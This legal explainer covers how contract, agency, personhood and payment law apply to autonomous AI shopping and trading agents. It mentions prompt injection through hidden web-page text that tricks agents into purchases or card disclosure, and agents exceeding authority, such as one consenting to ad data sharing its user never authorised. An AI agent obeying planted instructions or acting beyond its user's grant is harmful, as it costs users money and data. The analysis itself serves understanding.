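# How existing law applies to autonomous AI agents

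## What is an AI agent in law, and how can an older rule apply to it?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal without a person approving each step. Businesses and consumers now use agents to buy goods, sign contracts, phone people, post online, trade shares and drive cars. Most of the law on these activities is older than AI agents. Legislatures wrote it for human beings and companies, or for simpler machines such as automatic telephone diallers, so courts and regulators now have to decide how far its wording covers agents.

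Suppose an office manager tells an AI shopping assistant to reorder printer ink whenever the printer runs low and to spend no more than $80. Three weeks later, the assistant reads the ink level, searches several shops, compares cartridges, picks a seller, fills in the delivery address and pays with the office's card. The manager learns of the order when the box arrives. A chatbot would only have listed cartridges. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes language models as "copilots" that produce content on request, and AI agents as "autopilots" that act for a user with little human involvement.

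Lawyers have no agreed definition of "AI agent". *Mind the Gap* (2026), a comparison of legal and policy texts from many jurisdictions, found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in major treaties, statutes or regulations. The law firm Baker McKenzie uses one from the OECD, an intergovernmental policy body: "systems that perceive and act upon their environment with a degree of autonomy". A law can cover AI agents without using the word. The EU's AI Act does not define "agent" but regulates "AI systems", a category that depends on what a system does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats the omission as deliberate, since an AI agent meets every element of that category.

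### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

The word "agent" had a legal meaning long before programmers adopted it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that courts often follow, describes agency as a relationship between two persons. The principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents.

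Suppose the office had sent a clerk for the ink, and she had agreed to go. She owes the office loyalty and care, so she may not buy from her brother's shop at a higher price. She has authority to do what she reasonably believes the manager wanted, which might include paying for express delivery if a large print job is due that afternoon. If she never tells the shop that she is buying for someone else, the shop can hold her personally liable for the deal. These rules depend on the agent being able to agree, hold beliefs and lose money. Software cannot consent to anything, as Desai and Riedl point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), and the threat of liability does not restrain it as it restrains human agents.

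The Restatement calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" (quoted in Wu 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*). On that view, an office's AI assistant is a tool like its telephone, in a different category from a clerk.

Agency law is still part of the discussion. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in *Agentic AI Part II*, ranks it among the most important frameworks for AI agents. Kolt uses it to diagnose what can go wrong when a user delegates a task to an agent that knows things the user does not, has discretion, and may serve somebody else. But he doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on software that acts at great speed and whose decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl borrow from agency law only by analogy and put more trust in technical controls. Agency law is probably safest as a source of questions about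 what the office authorised, what the shop could reasonably believe, and whom the software was acting for. The answers determine the rights of the office and the shop, but not of the assistant, which has no rights.

### Why every rule ends at a person or a firm

A legal person is anything that the law treats as a holder of rights or duties. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) takes this definition from the jurist John Chipman Gray, who set it out in 1909. The definition does not depend on biology, and corporations, municipalities and ships all count as legal persons. A legislature could in principle make software a legal person too, but no US legislature has done so.

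The ink assistant therefore cannot own the cartridges or owe the price. The shop cannot sue it, and no regulator can fine it. It has no money for damages and, as Frankfurt Kurnit notes, cannot appear in court. A rule about its conduct has practical effect only if the rule applies to a person or firm that can pay or obey an order. The law makes this connection through attribution, which treats an act performed by software as the act of a particular person or firm.

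Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. A 2025 California statute bars a related defence. According to Baker McKenzie, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but may still contest causation and foreseeability.

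Some states have gone further and legislated against AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for artificial intelligence. The law defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of another person. Counts of these laws vary. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) includes a North Dakota law of 2023, but Liebman points out that legislators there removed the ban before passage and kept only a general definition of "person". *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio* adds Tennessee. These laws don't affect the ink order, because the assistant already had no legal status.

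Cullen O'Keefe and coauthors, whose article The Regulatory Review summarises in *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents without necessarily making them persons. This is hard to reconcile with Gray's definition, under which anything that bears a duty is already a person. It fits more easily with the legal scholar Visa Kurki's account, in which personhood is a bundle of capacities, such as contracting, owning property and answering for a wrong, and no single one is enough. Under either theory, full personhood has practical drawbacks. An agent that owned nothing could not pay damages, and Desai and Riedl warn that its personhood could shield the people behind it from liability.

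### The people behind the agent, and what a claimant must prove

The developer builds the model or the agent, the deployer puts it into service, and the user gives it a task. One firm can fill more than one role. In the ink example, the AI company that trained the underlying model is a developer. The software firm that built the shopping assistant on that model and sells it by subscription is both a developer and a deployer, and the office is the user.

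*AI Agents are not ready* argues that AI agents don't fit the two-party pattern of agency law, because trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an agent does. For instance, a developer can use instructions that the user never sees to steer a shopping agent towards retailers that share revenue with the developer. An office using the agent to buy ink might then pay a few dollars more and have no easy way of noticing. The law professor Christina Lee calls developers in this position "shadow principals". According to The Regulatory Review, she argues that existing agency law gives courts no clear basis for imposing certain protective duties on them.

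What an injured party has to prove depends on the rule. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, such as giving the assistant a card with no spending limit. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness or intent, and can apply to a manufacturer for a defective product or to an employer for an employee's wrongs. Some rules, including those against securities fraud, require scienter, which means guilty knowledge or intent. A private right of action allows the injured party, not only a regulator, to sue under a statute.

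### Three ways an older rule can apply

Some rules forbid an act no matter who or what performs it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Suppose the ink shop runs its own sales agent, and the agent tells buyers that only two cartridges remain when the warehouse holds hundreds. The false statement is a deceptive practice even though software wrote it. The Act empowers the Commission to proceed against "persons, partnerships, or corporations", so the order goes to the shop. Attribution is rarely hard here, because the shop used the agent to sell to its customers and took the money.

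Other rules mention machines explicitly, and the clearest example is the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which protects the validity of electronic contracts. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that acts independently and at least partly "without review or action by an individual" at the time. The ink assistant easily fits that definition, although Congress wrote it more than twenty years before such assistants existed. The same section defines a "person" as an individual, a company, a public body or another legal or commercial entity, and a transaction as something between persons. An electronic agent can therefore help to make a deal without being a party to it. Under the Act, nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other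 law, including the state statutes based on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, determines when an action is attributable to that person.

Telephone and vehicle laws use the same technique. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and federal vehicle safety law defines a motor vehicle as one "driven or drawn by mechanical power" and made mainly for public roads. Whether these laws cover a new device depends on how well it fits their wording. A self-driving taxi is plainly a motor vehicle. It was less obvious whether an AI-cloned human voice counts as "artificial", and the Federal Communications Commission had to rule on it.

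A rule can also place a duty on a person who uses or supervises a system. The Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to "establish, document, and maintain a system of risk management controls". The broker owes that duty whether the orders come from a human trader, a fixed algorithm or an AI agent. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify owners and remedy it, and faulty driving software can be such a defect. Bloomberg Government's *Businesses Already Face AI Compliance Issues With Existing Laws* (2025) explains that most firms that handle patients' medical data must meet the federal rules on consent and access controls, and that their AI tools must meet them too.

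Duties on users and supervisors adapt most easily to AI agents because they already apply to a person, so nobody needs to settle what the software is. But legislatures and regulators created these duties for particular trades, and a firm that sells an ink-buying assistant does not belong to one. That firm is governed mainly by the general duty to take reasonable care.

### Three ways it can fail

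Many statutes begin with "whoever" or "any person". The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against computer hacking, applies to whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". That word does not cover an AI agent. *Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) reports that in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over an AI shopping agent, a federal appeals court held in August 2026 that the user was the one who accessed the website. The claimant loses nothing if the software itself is not liable, because software was never going to pay damages. But a court may attribute the act to a person the claimant does not want to sue, and not to the company that built the tool.

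Rules that require intent raise a different problem. If the ink assistant misreads a pack size and orders four hundred cartridges, it has no purpose in the sense a fraud statute requires, and the manager did not want the cartridges either. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think this obstacle is smaller than it looks. They argue that judges, who have never been able to inspect a mind, already infer intent from conduct and impute it from one person to another, and could impute it to the humans behind an AI agent. This argument is persuasive where somebody set the agent up to get the forbidden result, or knew of it and carried on. It is much weaker where no human foresaw the result, because nobody then had a guilty state of mind, and imputing one would come close to strict liability.

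Other rules are based on the assumption that a human reads and decides. Consumer law relies heavily on disclosure, which means the seller must state the price, terms and risks so that the buyer can make an informed choice. Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work on EU consumer law is described in The Regulatory Review, argues that this fails when an AI agent does the buying. Suppose the ink shop's checkout page states in large type that the order starts a monthly subscription. The assistant processes the notice and completes the purchase, but the manager never sees it. The seller has complied with the disclosure rule, so a court looking only for a breach would find none, even though the notice did not protect the manager. Busch also warns that hidden instructions in web pages could trick an agent into making purchases its user did not want.

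### How few laws name AI agents

Few US laws or judicial decisions refer explicitly to AI agents, according to Baker McKenzie. Ropes & Gray says no precedent settled the question in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which was whether an AI agent that helps a user on a website accesses the site without authorisation. An executive order of June 2026 does mention AI agents, directing the Department of Justice to prioritise prosecuting people who use them to access data unlawfully. Prosecutors must still rely on existing criminal statutes.

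In 2026, US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act. The bill would give users a "right of delegation", which would let them appoint an AI agent as their authorised representative on large platforms and limit or withdraw its permission. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) observes that the bill would not settle when such an agent can legally bind its user. Even if it passed, whether the office and the ink shop had a deal would still depend on contract law.

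## Is a contract made by an AI agent binding?

A contract made by an AI agent is usually binding. In nearly every US state, a buyer whose software places an order can be bound by it, even if no human saw the terms. The law is much less settled when the software orders something the buyer did not want.

### How the statutes treat an order placed by software

The main statute is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model law that takes effect in a state only when the legislature enacts it. Every state except New York has enacted it, along with the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Some legislatures changed very little of the text. For example, the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* reproduces the model's section 14 almost word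 for word.

UETA stops a party from escaping a deal merely because it was electronic or a machine made it. It applies only where both parties have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances. Its drafters stressed that it is not a general contracting statute, and ordinary contract law still determines whether there was an offer and an acceptance, what the terms were, and whether a mistake undoes the deal.

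Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" much as the federal E-SIGN Act does, as a program that acts on its own without an individual's review. An AI shopping assistant fits this definition, though the drafters had simpler machines in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier when it receives data within preset limits. They foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce software able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left it to courts to interpret the definition accordingly. But they did not explain whether greater autonomy should make the person using the software more or less responsible for what it does.

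Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", and so can an electronic agent and a human, as when a shopper clicks "buy" on a website. A buyer therefore cannot deny that a contract exists by arguing that no human intended the particular purchase. According to the official comment, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

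Under Section 9, an electronic record, such as an order, is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". According to the comment, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent, which is described as a tool. A party can prove attribution in any manner, for instance by showing that the order came through a password-protected account. The other side can respond with evidence of forgery or hacking.

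E-SIGN matters most in New York, which has not adopted UETA. It protects a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound, but Congress never defined what makes a machine's action attributable. The AI company TinyFish reports that a Senate committee considering an earlier version of the bill treated attribution as a matter for existing common law, the law that judges have built up case by case. The gap caused little trouble for 25 years because automated systems did what somebody had specified, so the human decision behind an order was easy to find.

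### A hundred cartridges instead of ten

The office manager in the earlier example told an AI assistant to reorder printer ink and spend no more than $80. Suppose cartridges cost $8 each and the manager expected ten, but the assistant enters 100 in the quantity box. It charges $800 to the office's card, and the shop's website confirms the order automatically.

A contract almost certainly formed, because the assistant sent an order for a definite quantity at a definite price and the shop's system accepted it. Section 14 makes it irrelevant that no human on either side knew. The manager privately expected ten, but US courts generally judge agreement by what the parties outwardly communicated.

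Whether the assistant had authority is a harder question, because it broke an explicit limit. If a court treats the assistant as a tool, the order binds the office despite the limit. UETA's prefatory note supports this reading, stating that the actions of machines "will bind the user of the machine" whether or not a human reviewed the transaction. But the same note leaves attribution to other law, so a court could borrow from agency law instead. It would then look for apparent authority, which exists if something the office did led the shop to reasonably believe that the office had approved the order. The office gave the assistant its card and delivery address, so the shop probably wins on either approach.

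The result could change if the shop could see the agent's spending limit. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes technical protocols that tell a merchant how far an agent's authority to buy extends. A shop whose system received an $80 cap and then accepted an $800 order could hardly claim it believed the office had approved the order. The tool approach doesn't clearly account for the shop's knowledge of the limit, which is a good reason not to apply it mechanically. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (October 2025), courts had not yet applied common-law agency principles to autonomous AI.

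TinyFish describes a working-group memorandum submitted to UETA's drafters before they finished. It proposed that a machine's operations should count as its user's acts, but that the user should keep defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The last defence would fit the ink order well, but none of the four appears in the final text. An office that wants to undo the order has to rely on UETA's section on errors or on the general law of mistake.

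### Whose errors does section 10 cover?

Section 10 protects a person who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's automated system. If the manager had ordered from the shop's website in person and typed 100 instead of 10, the manager could have cancelled, provided the site offered no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The manager would have had to tell the shop promptly on learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return the cartridges, and not have used or benefited from any of them. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms of sale, but it can prevent the right from arising by adding a confirmation page that restates the order.

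The protection does not cover an error by the buyer's own assistant. It applies only when a human makes the mistake while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". In its official comment, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws says that an error by an electronic agent is a "system error" and falls outside this protection. Another paragraph of section 10 applies where the parties agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it. That might help two large companies with a standing supply agreement, but an office buying ink online has no such procedure.

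In one of the drafters' examples, a buyer sends an order for 100 widgets, and the buyer's own computer system changes it to 1,000. The drafters used this to illustrate a change in transmission, after the buyer had already settled the quantity and sent the order. The cartridge order differs because the AI assistant composed it, so there was no earlier, correct message to the shop. Even if a court treated the two orders alike, the office would still need an agreed security procedure.

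The Future of Privacy Forum reads section 10 more generously, as allowing individuals to avoid purchases made by AI agents if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. That reading fits the text poorly when the assistant works for the buyer, because section 10 requires the buyer to notify "the other person" and return the goods to that person, which makes sense only if the machine belonged to the seller. The reading is more plausible when a retailer supplies the assistant. For example, Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature orders goods from outside merchants for shoppers on Amazon's site. A shopper who mistypes a quantity there is dealing with Amazon's software, but the seller may be someone else, and a court would have to decide whose electronic agent the software was.

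Section 10 may also not protect a manager who buys for a company, because unlike section 14, it does not mention an individual acting "for another person".

The remaining option is the general law of mistake. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Contracts, to which UETA's drafters refer, a party can avoid a contract for its own mistake about a basic assumption if the mistake had a material adverse effect on the exchange and the party did not bear the risk of it. The party must also show that enforcement would be unconscionable, or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. Enforcing an $800 ink bill is unlikely to be unconscionable. The office's better argument is that the shop had reason to know of the mistake, perhaps because its records showed a small customer that had never bought more than ten cartridges at a time. But the office chose to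 let software buy without a check, so a court might well decide that the office bore the risk.

Virginia enacted a companion model law for software licences and other computer information that went further. The Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000) lets a court grant "appropriate relief" when dealings between electronic agents result from fraud, "electronic mistake, or the like". The statute does not cover printer ink, but it shows that legislators at the time knew how to write a remedy for machine error and put one into a different act.

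### Mispriced trades in Singapore

The leading decision on mistake in contracts between machines is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it, using a program that based its orders on prices from other exchanges. In April 2017 the company changed some passwords and forgot to update this program to match. The program lost access to outside prices, and the number of orders on the exchange fell. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay it. The software automatically closed their positions by buying ether for them at the best price on offer.

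That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its software needed a price even when the exchange had no orders, so one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback of ten bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. Thirteen trades went through at about the fallback price, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that would normally have fetched about 12. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

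Four of the five judges held that the trades were binding and that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them. The contracts formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer, although nobody knew of it at the time. Quoine relied on unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release a party who was mistaken about a fundamental term if the other side knew of the mistake. The majority found no mistake about the price, because both programs had worked as designed. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not fail.

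The majority then considered whose knowledge would matter if that mistake did count. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the judges looked at the programmer's state of mind. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he set it in order to profit from that. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to protect the firm against unexpected events, and the defence failed. The relevant period ran from the programming until the trades, so a firm that discovers its software is about to profit from other people's errors, and leaves it running for that purpose, cannot rely on its earlier innocence.

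Jonathan Mance dissented. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term, but he would have let Quoine cancel the trades under equity, a more flexible branch of the law. On seeing the trades the next morning, B2C2 had emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance thought any human trader would have recognised a fundamental mistake at once. He saw no bar to cancelling the trades, because nobody had suffered a detriment and no third party's interests prevented it. The majority thought this reasoning artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade through algorithms and had not agreed to a chance to review trades and reject them.

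The majority's approach is better in a fast market, where traders need to know whether a completed trade will stand. Before the reversal, B2C2's software had already made sales on nine other exchanges equal to nearly a third of the bitcoin at issue. Mance's approach, which asks what both sides would have recognised on first reading an order, is better for the ink order. It risks little if the cartridges are still in their box and the shop can resell them.

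The majority's test is difficult to apply to an AI agent in any case. Nobody programmed the ink assistant to order 100 cartridges, and its developer would almost never have known anything about the order. It would be more useful to ask what the people running the shop's software knew. If the shop had learned that AI assistants sometimes add a zero, and had set its system to accept such orders without a query, its knowledge would resemble the kind the Singapore judges were looking for. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* notes that both Quoine and Air Canada, in the chatbot case, argued that the software was more than a tool. Quoine wanted the software's knowledge to count against the firm that used it, and Air Canada wanted to avoid responsibility for its chatbot, but both lost.

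UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no legal force until a country enacts it, but it addresses unexpected results more directly than UETA does. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. Under this rule, the dispute between the office and the ink shop would be about what the shop's records showed, which seems a more sensible inquiry than one into a programmer's state of mind.

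### Ratification, and the disputes that may follow

A buyer can also become bound later by ratifying the order, which means approving it even though it was unauthorised when it was placed. If the manager unpacks all 100 cartridges, loads a few into the printer and lets the charge stand, the office has probably ratified the order. It cannot ratify the purchase of ten cartridges and reject the other ninety. If the manager writes to the shop the same afternoon and leaves the box sealed, the office has not ratified the order. Ratification belongs to agency law, so a court would apply it to software by analogy, but sales law gives much the same result because a buyer who treats delivered goods as its own has accepted them. Payment law separately determines whether the card issuer must refund the $800.

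Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now runs the American Arbitration Association, and David Hoffman, a contract law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expect the doctrine of ratification to cause trouble on a much larger scale. Their 2026 paper, *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*, argues that without such infrastructure, courts will settle disputes over AI agents with doctrines designed for humans, at high cost and with unpredictable results. Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?* gives the main example, in which a company grants a purchasing agent broad authority and the agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers over one weekend. Because of a configuration error, it accepts a clause requiring the company to cover certain supplier losses. On Monday the staff notice nothing, accept the goods and pay the invoices.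 The suppliers can then argue that the company ratified every term by taking the benefit of the contracts, even though nobody had read the clause on losses.

The suppliers' difficulty is that a principal does not normally ratify what it does not know about, and the company knew about the goods but not the clause. Hoffman answers that the rule against wilful blindness can defeat a plea of ignorance. That is convincing if the company had logs and alerts and chose not to look at them, or designed the process so that nobody would. It is less convincing for the first Monday, when the staff had no reason to suspect anything, though the company's excuse would be much weaker by the second month of paying the same suppliers.

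A misconfigured agent can also repeat the same error in thousands of contracts, and identical errors are well suited to a class action. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), which summarises a discussion with both authors, adds the problem of proving what an AI agent agreed to. When two agents negotiate, there may be published terms, negotiated changes, logs on each side and the settings of the platform between them, and no accepted rule determines which of these is the contract. TinyFish describes an experiment on a mock website in which researchers asked an agent to subscribe to a creator. The agent also consented to sharing the user's data for personalised advertising because it concluded that this step was required, although the user had authorised only the subscription. Section 14 would not settle whether the consent was binding, because it leaves the terms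 of a contract to ordinary law.

McCormack and Hoffman want the companies that build these systems to agree on records and dispute procedures before lawsuits begin. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, which announced the paper, also invites the institutions that support this commerce to help shape the rules. The association sells dispute resolution and would benefit from that. Reliable records are still needed, because without them neither the shop nor the office can show what the assistant accepted.

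The legal scholar James Toomey doubts that contracts made entirely by AI systems deserve enforcement. In an article that Hoffman discusses, Toomey imagines two language models exchanging an offer and an acceptance for 1,000 widgets. He argues that the models are not trying to communicate anything, so their words may lack the kind of meaning a contract needs, even though a bystander would see a deal. He adds that the usual reasons for enforcing promises, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who relied on a promise, all depend on people's mental states. He thinks the better rule is to enforce what people really agreed to and use their outward words as evidence of it. Two people can still agree to be bound by whatever a machine produces.

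Hoffman accepts much of the theory but thinks it misses the cases that will reach court, in which owners authorised the agent but not the particular transaction. The supplier who shipped the widgets relied on the order, regardless of the software's intent. Hoffman also points to section 14, which nearly every state legislature has adopted and which does not mention a machine's mental state. His most practical objection is that if "my agent did it, not me" were a complete defence, companies would deploy agents more aggressively and disclaim more of what they do. This is a strong reason to hold the ink office to an ordinary order, but a much weaker one for letting the shop keep $800 when its own records made the error obvious.

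## Who bears the loss when an agent makes a wrong payment?

In the United States, a consumer who lets an AI agent use a card or bank account usually cannot make the bank pay for the agent's mistakes. If a thief gets into the account, the bank bears most or all of the loss. The law is less certain when a fraudulent web page tricks the agent. Credit cards generally protect the consumer better than debit cards.

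These rules divide losses between the consumer and the bank. They do not determine whether the purchase is binding, so a buyer might recover the money from a card issuer and still owe the shop the price.

### What counts as an unauthorised payment

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards and other electronic payments from a consumer's bank account, and the Truth in Lending Act covers credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the first Act through Regulation E and the second through Regulation Z. Both regulations limit how much a consumer can lose to an unauthorised payment. The bank has to prove that a disputed payment was authorised, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026).

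Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and from which the consumer "receives no benefit". The definition excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the access device (a card, PIN or other means of paying from the account), unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the consumer is "fully liable" if, for example, a family member or co-worker given the device makes payments beyond what the consumer allowed.

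Regulation Z's test is whether the person who used the credit card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which state law determines. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* takes the same approach as Regulation E to a relative or co-worker who overspends. But credit card users can also dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that the merchant then bears the loss in practice.

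For an unauthorised debit, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly she reports it. Under the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, she can lose at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that her access device is lost or stolen, and at most $500 if she takes longer. She must also report any unauthorised transfer on her statement within 60 days of the bank sending the statement. If she misses that deadline, there is no limit on her liability for later transfers that a timely report would have prevented. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, carelessness does not raise these limits, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. The cap for credit cards is $50.

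### Can software be the "person other than the consumer"?

Regulation E, as Lexaris reproduces it, defines a person as "a natural person or an organization". An AI agent is neither. A consumer could therefore argue that the exclusion does not apply to her because she never gave her card to a "person". But if the agent is not a person, the payment was never unauthorised, because the definition of an unauthorised payment requires that a "person other than the consumer" started it.

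A court is more likely to attribute the payment to somebody. If it sees the agent as the consumer's tool, the consumer made the payment. If it treats the payment as the act of the company that runs the agent, someone other than the consumer started it, but she gave that company access, so the exclusion applies. She loses either way, though she might still argue that she did not furnish anything, because many agents pay with a token, a substitute card number issued by the card network. That argument looks weak if she asked for the token.

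Goodwin considers it largely settled that the user bears the loss rather than the bank, but the Consumer Bankers Association, whose members would benefit from the exclusion, calls its application to AI agents "unclear, at best". Goodwin is probably right about ordinary mistakes, since every plausible reading of the definition leaves the loss with the user.

### One $900 purchase, four ways

A student asks a shopping assistant to buy a particular laptop and connects her card. In each of the cases below, something goes wrong and she is $900 out of pocket.

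| What happened | Who probably bears the loss on a debit card | Who probably bears the loss on a credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misreads the request and buys the wrong laptop | The student | The shop, if the student refuses the laptop and her dispute succeeds |
| The student set a limit of $600 and the assistant spends $900 | The student | The shop, on the same condition |
| A malicious web page sends the assistant to a fake shop | Doubtful | The fake shop or the card issuer |
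| A thief takes over the student's account with the assistant | The bank, except for $50 or sometimes more | The card issuer, often in full |

The wrong laptop is the easiest case for the bank, because the student gave the assistant her card and told it to buy a laptop, and it did. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* reaches the same conclusion about an agent that orders the wrong replacement filter at double the price. With a credit card, she can refuse the laptop and dispute the charge, but the shop will answer that it delivered what the assistant ordered. Some purchases are hard to refuse. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a flight within the user's instructions but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck the bags and board the next plane.

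The student is liable for the full $900, including the $300 over her limit, because the CFPB's comment covers a person who "exceeds the authority given". Her instruction to the assistant does not count as notice to the bank. She would have a better argument if the bank had received notice of the $600 limit and paid anyway, but the comment mentions only notice that the person's transfers "are no longer authorized", which is more than a cap on their size.

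The malicious page is the most doubtful case, and the result may depend on how the trick works. Suppose hidden text on the page gets the student's assistant to type her card number into a fake checkout, and criminals then use the number. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it got the access device "from the consumer through fraud or robbery". A bank could object that the criminals deceived the assistant, not the consumer, but that would be an odd reason to deny protection if the assistant is her tool. Now suppose the assistant itself sends $900 to the fake shop. It had her permission to use the card, so the payment looks more like a scam in which the victim pays willingly, and the bank has a good argument that she authorised it. Regulation Z gives her more protection here because its comment also covers someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction, through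 fraud or robbery". She can also dispute the charge because no laptop arrived.

The thief is plainly a person without authority. If he spends the $900 before the student discovers the theft, and she reports it promptly, she loses at most $50. If she discovers the theft on Monday, does nothing, and he spends the money on Friday, she can lose $500, provided the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented it. She could lose all $900 if she ignored an earlier unauthorised charge on a statement for more than 60 days and he then took the money. With a credit card she may lose nothing, because an issuer cannot hold a cardholder liable when someone without authority orders goods online using only the details printed on the card. The major card networks also promise zero liability for unauthorised payments on credit and debit cards, but the payments in the first two cases were probably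 authorised.

The office that received 100 ink cartridges has fewer rights than the student. Regulation E protects only consumers' accounts. Regulation Z's $50 cap covers business credit cards, but its right to dispute unaccepted goods does not, so the office has to rely on the shop, the card issuer and the card network's own rules. A business that pays by bank transfer may be even worse off. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. Goodwin explains that if the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it.

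### What the CFPB and the card networks have decided

Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) found no CFPB rule or guidance on payments by AI agents as of November 2026. In August 2025 the agency asked for comments on who may act as a consumer's "representative", but that rulemaking is about access to financial data and does not decide who bears a loss. Eli Clemens of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the CFPB to clarify that consumers who authorise an agent do not give up all their rights to have errors corrected.

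A New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions*, 2026). This would put the loss on the party best able to prevent it, but Regulation E offers little help. It imposes a bank's duties on some firms that issue their own means of access to an account without an agreement with the bank. Even if an AI provider were one of those firms, it would be liable only for unauthorised transfers. To recover the loss on the wrong laptop, the student would have to bring an ordinary contract or tort claim against the provider.

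Card networks have moved faster than the CFPB. Visa published a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). Under the October edition of Visa's rules, as Chargeflow describes them, an agent provider must get the cardholder's consent and verify their identity before it stores a card or acts on payment instructions. The agent may use only criteria that the cardholder has set, the instructions must have an expiry date, and the order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days.

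The same rules, as quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, make the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". A bank will probably cite that clause against the student in the first two cases. The clause should not matter in the case of the thief, because Regulation E does not allow an agreement between a consumer and a bank to increase the consumer's liability for an unauthorised transfer. Mastercard's public rules did not mention AI agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them, and Mastercard's separate guidance on agent payments does not specify who is liable.

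Neither network has created a separate dispute procedure for agents. Under the existing procedure, the outcome depends on whether the cardholder authorised the payment, but TinyFish points out that the dispute files have no field for what the user asked the agent to do or how the agent interpreted it. The bank might see a $900 charge at a real shop and have no way to tell whether the student had asked for that laptop.

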